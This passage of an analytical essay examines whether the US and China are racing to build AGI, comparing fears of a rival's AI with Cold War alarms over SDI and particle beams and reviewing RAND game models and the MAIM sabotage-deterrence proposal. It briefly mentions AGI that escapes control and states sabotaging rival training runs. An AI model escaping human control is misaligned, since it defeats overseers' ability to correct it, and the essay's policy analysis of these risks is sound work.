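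Congress did not set up the programme. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration described a race for global dominance, but it left private companies to build the models and promised them fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres and help with exports. That November an executive order launched the Genesis Mission and compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order aimed to use the Energy Department's computers and scientific data to speed up research, a much narrower goal than AGI.

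American official language has since become harder to interpret. In September 2026 the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Altman said they had agreed in it to establish safety standards. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. A Chinese official who took the phrase to mean AI far beyond human ability, its usual sense, could mistake an ordinary policy document for evidence of a crash programme.

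### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

China's main 2017 national plan aims to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is more specific and mostly concerns applications. It calls for AI in industry, science, health care and public services, and sets targets for the adoption of new AI devices and agents of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping likewise called for AI development oriented towards applications.

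The best official evidence for a race is a Politburo statement of April 2023 that China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", which includes ordinary chatbots. Company leaders have been clearer. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as the company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke of going beyond it to superintelligence. But these are private ambitions, and American companies have announced similar ones without a government programme to build AGI.

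Some of the evidence against a race is weaker than it looks. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese companies use less computing power and accept some loss of performance. They may have chosen this approach, but export controls would also force it on them. Adoption targets do not rule out a secret project, since a government could pursue both. Publishing model weights is somewhat better evidence, because a government that expected a decisive advantage from its best models would probably not let companies give them away. However, the companies might be keeping their best models private and publishing only the second-best.

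Published American intelligence does not settle whether China is racing to build AGI. In their March 2025 annual threat assessment, the intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. China could gain that influence by selling cheap, useful products without ever building AGI. In April 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was "not years" but months away, according to Axios. That warning was about how soon such AI would exist, and would apply whether or not Beijing had decided to race.

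The public record clearly shows that China wants to lead in AI and that several of its companies want to build AGI. There is much less support for the claim that the state has organised a race to build it first. The evidence would be stronger if the state ordered the country's scarce chips to be pooled in one laboratory, or if China's best companies suddenly stopped releasing their models' weights. In October 2026, Moonshot was still promising to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro within two weeks.

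## How fear of a rival's AGI compares with the Cold War alarms

Beijing may not be racing to build AGI, but American officials could still act as though it were, and Chinese officials could make the same mistake about Washington. Gorbachev similarly gave up deep nuclear cuts at Reykjavik over space weapons that nobody had built. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues examine how fears of a rival's AGI might lead to war. The contributors mean different things by AGI, and their forecasts put it anywhere from about two to thirty years away.

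| Contributor | Meaning of AGI | Expected arrival | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karl Mueller | AI that does many important tasks better than people and can improve itself | 2030s or later | What leaders believe about it |
| Sarah Kreps | A system that reasons, learns and plans on its own across many fields | In 15 to 30 years | A long period of uncertainty beforehand |
| Miles Brundage | Avoids relying on the term, but expects AI to do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people | End of 2027 | The speed of the race |
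| James Fearon | Anything from existing models to superintelligence | No date | Terrorism and subversion, more than conquest |

### Acting on a belief

Mueller argues that the AI race could cause a war only if a government had a motive to attack and concluded that attacking was worth the risk. The motive most closely tied to AGI is the fear that a rival is about to become far more powerful. This fear could lead to a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from gaining a future capability. The attackers might target data centres, chip factories, power stations or researchers, using anything from missiles to hackers and assassins.

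Leaders can only decide whether to attack based on what they believe about AGI, so a government that expects a rival's AGI to end its independence may attack even if the AGI would not have done so. Mueller therefore thinks leaders' beliefs about the rate of progress matter more than the true rate. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat would feel the same desperation that led Japan's leaders into a disastrous war in 1941.

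Some American writers already hold strong enough beliefs. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *The Free World Must Prevail*, predicted that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US Marine Corps University Press, expects AI to exceed human ability within about a decade, followed by an "immediate and total disruption" of strategic thought. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe a RAND exercise in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to AGI. Participants who thought the first to get AGI would gain an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. This was only an exercise, but their advice followed from their belief, as Mueller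 would expect.

Mueller also gives reasons for calm. Leaders rarely start wars they know to be very risky, and China may not want to stop American progress. It could let American companies make the discoveries, obtain the results by espionage, and try to apply them better. If China had that plan, an attack would damage its own source of discoveries.

### Whether a faster race is safer

Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who described how one country's efforts to protect itself can make others feel less safe, especially if they cannot tell defence from offence. Her example is 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow misjudged each other in crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that a short race would be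 safer than a long one, provided that governments could estimate each other's progress from published test results and the size of their data centres. Once AGI existed, it might help to prevent wars by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the speed itself is the danger, because companies in a hurry neglect safety. In 2025, outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had all said in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated weapons respond to one another so fast that a battle escalates before anyone can intervene. Nuclear deterrence became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy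 and military contacts, but he expects AI to change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

The disagreement is largely about transparency. Kreps argues that a fast race is safe only if the competitors let one another watch, and she admits that opening up alone may put a country at a disadvantage. Brundage's examples suggest that competitors under pressure skimp on testing, which is one of the things outsiders would need to see.

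Neither Kreps nor Brundage discusses the Cold War beam projects, but the projects give some support to both of their arguments. Keegan's theory about Semipalatinsk survived for years because nobody could inspect the site, as Kreps would expect. Soviet leaders rushed the launch of the Skif-DM spacecraft and lost it to a software error. This fits Brundage's concern, though there is no proof that the rush caused the error.

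### What AGI would have to do to defeat nuclear weapons

Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that AGI is unlikely to give any country the power to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. A nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than a tenth of the population of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade, and they would still do so if AGI made the American economy several times larger.

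To change this, AGI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. An attacker striking first would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at the same moment, and could not rehearse the strike. As a hypothetical example, if the attacker had to destroy 500 weapons and had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 500 would be less than 1 per cent. At 99.9 per cent each, it would be about 61 per cent.

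An attack on the enemy's command network would avoid this arithmetic by disabling everything at once. Fearon replies that the effect would probably be temporary, and that governments can isolate their command systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now. He also imagines AGI building a perfect defence, the "Star Wars" shield that Reagan wanted. The other side could still use decoys and missiles that change course at random, or smuggle small bombs into the country in advance. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences.

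Some of his limits apply to any computer, however intelligent. No computer could predict which route a general will choose by tossing a coin in private. It would also be hard to tell whether an AGI's forecasts of wars were any good, because there are too few comparable wars to test them on. Kreps hopes that shared simulations would calm a crisis, but the governments using them would have no good way to check them.

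Fearon accepts that his argument fails if AGI can control the minds of enemy leaders, but he considers such control fanciful. He also accepts that a modest improvement in first-strike weapons could lead the other side to build more missiles or put them on higher alert. His greater worry is that AGI will help small groups make biological weapons or spread distrust through whole societies.

Fearon's method is close to that of the physicists who assessed SDI. They made generous assumptions about the defence's laser and asked how an opponent would respond, and he does the same with one country's AGI. But the physicists' conclusions did not stop Gorbachev from fearing SDI, and if Mueller is right about beliefs, Fearon's may not reassure a frightened government either.

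### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a way to stop any country from seizing control of superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The central idea of their plan is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), which they compare to nuclear mutual assured destruction. The plan also includes keeping advanced chips from dangerous actors and staying competitive.

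If one country tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start by secretly spoiling the training of a model and, if necessary, go on to damage data centres. A government that expects this response has little to gain from trying.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory. A country that reached superintelligence before an attack might also be able to block it, which gives each side a reason to hurry. His main objection is that intelligence agencies could not tell when to act, because progress towards superintelligence has no obvious threshold. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity for a sign that might never be clear.

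A calculation with invented figures illustrates how bad this could be. Suppose that in any month there is a 3 per cent chance that a rival is on the verge of superintelligence. An agency's monthly assessment detects this 90 per cent of the time, but also raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of ordinary months. When the alarm sounds, the chance that it is right is

0.03 × 0.9 / (0.03 × 0.9 + 0.97 × 0.1) = 22 per cent

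Nearly four alarms in five would be false. If the monthly errors were independent, the agency would have a 72 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing was happening. A government could demand more evidence before attacking, but would then be more likely to miss the real event.

Hendrycks later answered the critics in an essay with Adam Khoja. One possible answer is already in the original proposal, which predicts that threatened states will sabotage a rival whether or not anyone adopts a doctrine. If so, false alarms are dangerous with or without a doctrine, and each side might at least learn from open warnings what to avoid. But a declared policy would make it easier for officials to order an attack on weak evidence. Mazarr adds that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards, because the Cold War stayed cold when neither side could gain by striking first,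 while MAIM relies on a standing threat to do so.

Mazarr would prefer the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence gathering, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and make their societies better able to withstand AI-related disasters. This plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in many small steps. He concedes that a single decisive threshold could revive the temptation to attack.

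### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop a similar idea for RAND in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disable and to prepare to counter new weapons that a rival might develop with AI. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race goes and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

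*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog post about the strategy, objects that AGI, unlike nuclear weapons, might improve itself. A country that survived the transition intact could then be too far behind to matter. This would be a serious problem if AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence. If Fearon is right that it cannot, a country that fell behind would lose wealth and influence but could still defend itself.

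Rideout and MAIM also conflict over whether to protect data centres. MAIM works only if data centres are vulnerable to rivals, and Mueller notes that a country might leave its AI industry exposed on purpose to reassure others. The ABM Treaty followed the same reasoning when it left both superpowers open to retaliation. A heavily protected American data centre might therefore worry Beijing for the same reason SDI worried Moscow, although none of these strategists draws the parallel. Mueller points out that most protective measures provide little offensive power, but interceptors have none, and Soviet planners still feared what the United States might dare to do under their protection.

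### RAND's model of the choice to accelerate

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reduce the race to a single decision. Each of two countries chooses whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by neglecting safety, without knowing the other's choice. The paper defines AGI as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance, and assumes that exactly one country develops it first.

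Getting AGI first is worth A, and getting it second is worth B. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still gets AGI first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, because the resulting AGI is more likely to escape control or help someone build a terrible weapon.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. It therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and pays c. If

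(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

then accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both countries accelerate, and each ends up worse off by c than if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If c is larger than the gain, mutual restraint becomes stable, but so does mutual acceleration. Once the rival has accelerated, a country suffers c anyway and only lowers its chance of winning by holding back.

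Suppose A is 100, B is 40, x is 0.3 and c is 20. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 60 = 12, which is less than the cost of 20. One country's expected results are then as follows.

| Its own choice | Rival goes at the normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 70 | 38 |
| Accelerate | 62 | 50 |

Both countries would prefer to go at the normal pace, for 70 each, than to both accelerate, for 50 each, but their choices depend on what each expects of the other. If r is the probability that the rival accelerates, going at the normal pace is worth 70 − 32r and accelerating is worth 62 − 12r, so a country should accelerate if r is above 40 per cent. This threshold follows from Abraham and colleagues' payoffs, though they do not calculate it. An intelligence report that wrongly raised the estimate from 30 to 50 per cent would be enough to start a race that neither country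 wanted.

Exaggerating the prize has a similar effect. If officials believe that A is 200 instead of 100, the gain from accelerating alone rises to 32. That exceeds the cost, so even a country sure its rival will hold back would accelerate.

In another version of the model, the countries choose repeatedly, and each round passes without AGI with probability p. Meanwhile they profit from ordinary AI progress. Each receives C if both go at the normal pace, while a country that accelerates alone receives F. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable when

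((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

With c reduced to 5 in the earlier example, the bracket equals 7. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, C must exceed F by at least 0.8. If the chance is 50 per cent, C must exceed F by at least 7, so holding back is harder when AGI seems near. The condition is demanding even when AGI seems distant, because a country would normally expect to earn more from ordinary AI progress by accelerating. Countries can relax this condition by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other cheats, but then each must be able to detect cheating.

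The model assumes that both countries would gain and lose the same amounts, that governments control the pace of their companies, and that AGI will certainly arrive. It also assumes that both have the same accurate information about the benefits and risks, and so leaves out the kind of misjudgement behind both Cold War alarms. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and add that a country might do better by coming second and copying. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) uses other games to study the race and likewise finds that shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

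### How the fears are alike

Fearon mentions SDI, but none of these strategists compares fear of AGI in detail with the Cold War alarms over SDI and Soviet particle beams. The similarities are therefore inferences from the records of both cases.

In both cases, observers have to infer what a rival is trying to do and how soon it will succeed. Keegan knew the size of a building but not its purpose, and analysts who photograph a data centre from space have the same problem. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers pursuing kinds of progress other than AGI, partly because of industry constraints and Beijing's priorities. An American who assumes that AGI is China's only goal may see every new data centre as a step towards it.

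A declared goal can also cause alarm long before anyone reaches it. SDI frightened Moscow when it was little more than a speech and a research budget. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it. He asks how a small lead in AI models would become military domination, and how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Gorbachev's advisers had reported American hopes for SDI in a way he could mistake for a forecast. Chinese officials could easily report an American executive's hopes for AGI in the same way.

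Defensive work can also look offensive to a rival. A laser that could hit a rising missile might also hit an airfield, and an AI model that finds weaknesses in a country's own software can find them in a rival's. Because the same model can be used for defense or attack, neither government can show that it wants only the defensive use.

Finally, some of the people who raise the alarm profit from it. Soviet weapons designers welcomed SDI because it helped them get funding. Mueller advises the US government not to exaggerate the military power of AGI, but he expects companies to make large claims to attract investors, and expects those claims to get more attention than the government's. This is a reason to check the claims, but they aren't necessarily false, and companies that exaggerate what their models can do this year may turn out to be right about next year.

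### Where the comparison fails

Advanced AI already works. More than a billion people use it, and AI models have solved famous open problems in mathematics. No country ever had a particle beam that could destroy a missile. A government that fears rapid progress in a rival's AI therefore has much better grounds than Keegan did. But an AI that can disarm a nuclear power remains as hypothetical as the beam was. In the Cold War cases, analysts tended to underestimate weapons that someone had already built and to overestimate those that nobody had built. An official today could make both mistakes by assuming that China cannot match an existing American model and that the next model will win a war.

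Governments can also test a rival's released models, which makes a mistake like Keegan's much less likely for those models. Testing does little to calm fears about unreleased models, which a frightened government would care about most.

Physicists who doubted that beam weapons would arrive soon were right for decades, whereas AI has repeatedly gone on to do things that sceptics said it could not. In 2025 Brundage predicted that AI would surpass people in almost all of mathematics and programming by the end of that year. He may have been early, but the proofs of 2026 make his prediction look much less extravagant. Officials should therefore give little weight to a bare assertion that AGI will not work. Fearon's doubts, however, concern what a nuclear-armed opponent could do in response, and AI's success in mathematics does not bear on that.

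Private companies lead AGI development. They publish results and advertise their products, so Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, expect rivals to notice major breakthroughs fairly quickly. The United States also has so many companies and data centres that sabotage would be difficult. But a government can't easily promise restraint on behalf of companies it doesn't control. Mueller suggests that this lack of control might even reassure Chinese leaders, if they doubt that Washington could command an AGI built by a private laboratory.

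The strongest reason for more alarm about AGI is that AI can speed up AI research, whereas a laser does not help to design a better laser. Suppose that two countries are six months apart, and that AI of a certain ability makes research five times as fast. In the six months before its rival reaches that level, the leader makes 30 months' worth of progress at the old speed. The rival is still six months behind, but the gap in ability is five times as large. If that gap were enough to win a war, the leader would have six months to use it.

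The calendar gap may grow too. According to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As models improve, a country can use more of this power to run experiments and AI systems that do research, and so move faster than a rival with equally good ideas. Parrack argues that this gives the United States room to slow down, but a Chinese official might see it as a reason to act before the advantage grows.

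Several things could keep such a lead from becoming decisive. Mazarr expects abilities to advance unevenly, so that no country is ever ahead in everything. Fearon notes that even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, testing and trained soldiers, which could take longer than six months. A rival could also steal the leading model or learn from its answers. These are good reasons to doubt a sudden victory, but they are forecasts about something that has never happened, so they deserve less confidence than the physicists' calculations about mirrors and magnets.

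### Which remedies carry over

Outside physicists corrected much of the exaggeration about beams because they could calculate the limits of any design. There is no similar way to calculate how capable an AI model can become or when it will get there. Technical review is more useful for claims about what AI would do in a war. A panel of submarine officers, nuclear engineers and AI researchers could list the steps a disarming strike would require and estimate each one, much as the American Physical Society's group did for lasers in 1987. None of these strategists proposes such a panel, and it would probably need secret information that the physicists did not need.

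Comparing several explanations is the Cold War lesson that applies best to AGI, because it does not depend on the technology. Suppose that Chinese companies stopped publishing their models' weights. This might mean that Beijing had begun a secret race to AGI, or only that the companies wanted to charge for their best products. Suppose also that an analyst had put the chance of a race at 20 per cent, and thought such secrecy 90 per cent likely in a race and 60 per cent likely without one. The news should then raise the analyst's estimate of a race to about 27 per cent. An analyst who never considers the commercial explanation will be far more alarmed. The method can still fail if the analyst does not think of the right explanation, as happened at Semipalatinsk.

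AI will be harder to inspect than the laser at Sary Shagan, where visitors could compare the mirror and power supply with the Pentagon's claims. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look almost the same, and an inspector who saw enough to tell them apart would also learn valuable secrets. They suggest that leading countries and companies agree to make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on distinct hardware.

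Brundage is more hopeful about counting chips, since only a few companies make the most advanced ones and large data centres are hard to hide. But he acknowledges that a country can rent computers abroad, and that a count doesn't show what the chips are used for or how good the software is. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for faster work on technology that would let parties who distrust each other verify an agreement. Until that technology exists, a visit to a data centre might build some trust but could not rule out a secret project elsewhere.

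One Soviet response to SDI was to plan ways to defeat it, which was cheaper than copying it. Much of Fearon's argument relies on the same approach, and Rideout wants the United States to adopt it as policy. A country worried about AI-guided attacks on its nuclear forces can disperse its launchers, add decoys and isolate its command systems without building AGI. RAND researchers also argue that a country that handles AI accidents well may gain a competitive advantage, so some of this spending could be worthwhile even without an attack.

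Countermeasures work less well against the economic effects of AGI. A decoy can draw fire away from a missile, but it cannot stop a rival from developing better medicines or cheaper factories, and a country that wants those will have to build or buy similar AI. Some countermeasures would also alarm a rival more than others. A country that isolates its own command network threatens nobody, but planting sabotage software in a rival's data centre could look like the start of a war.
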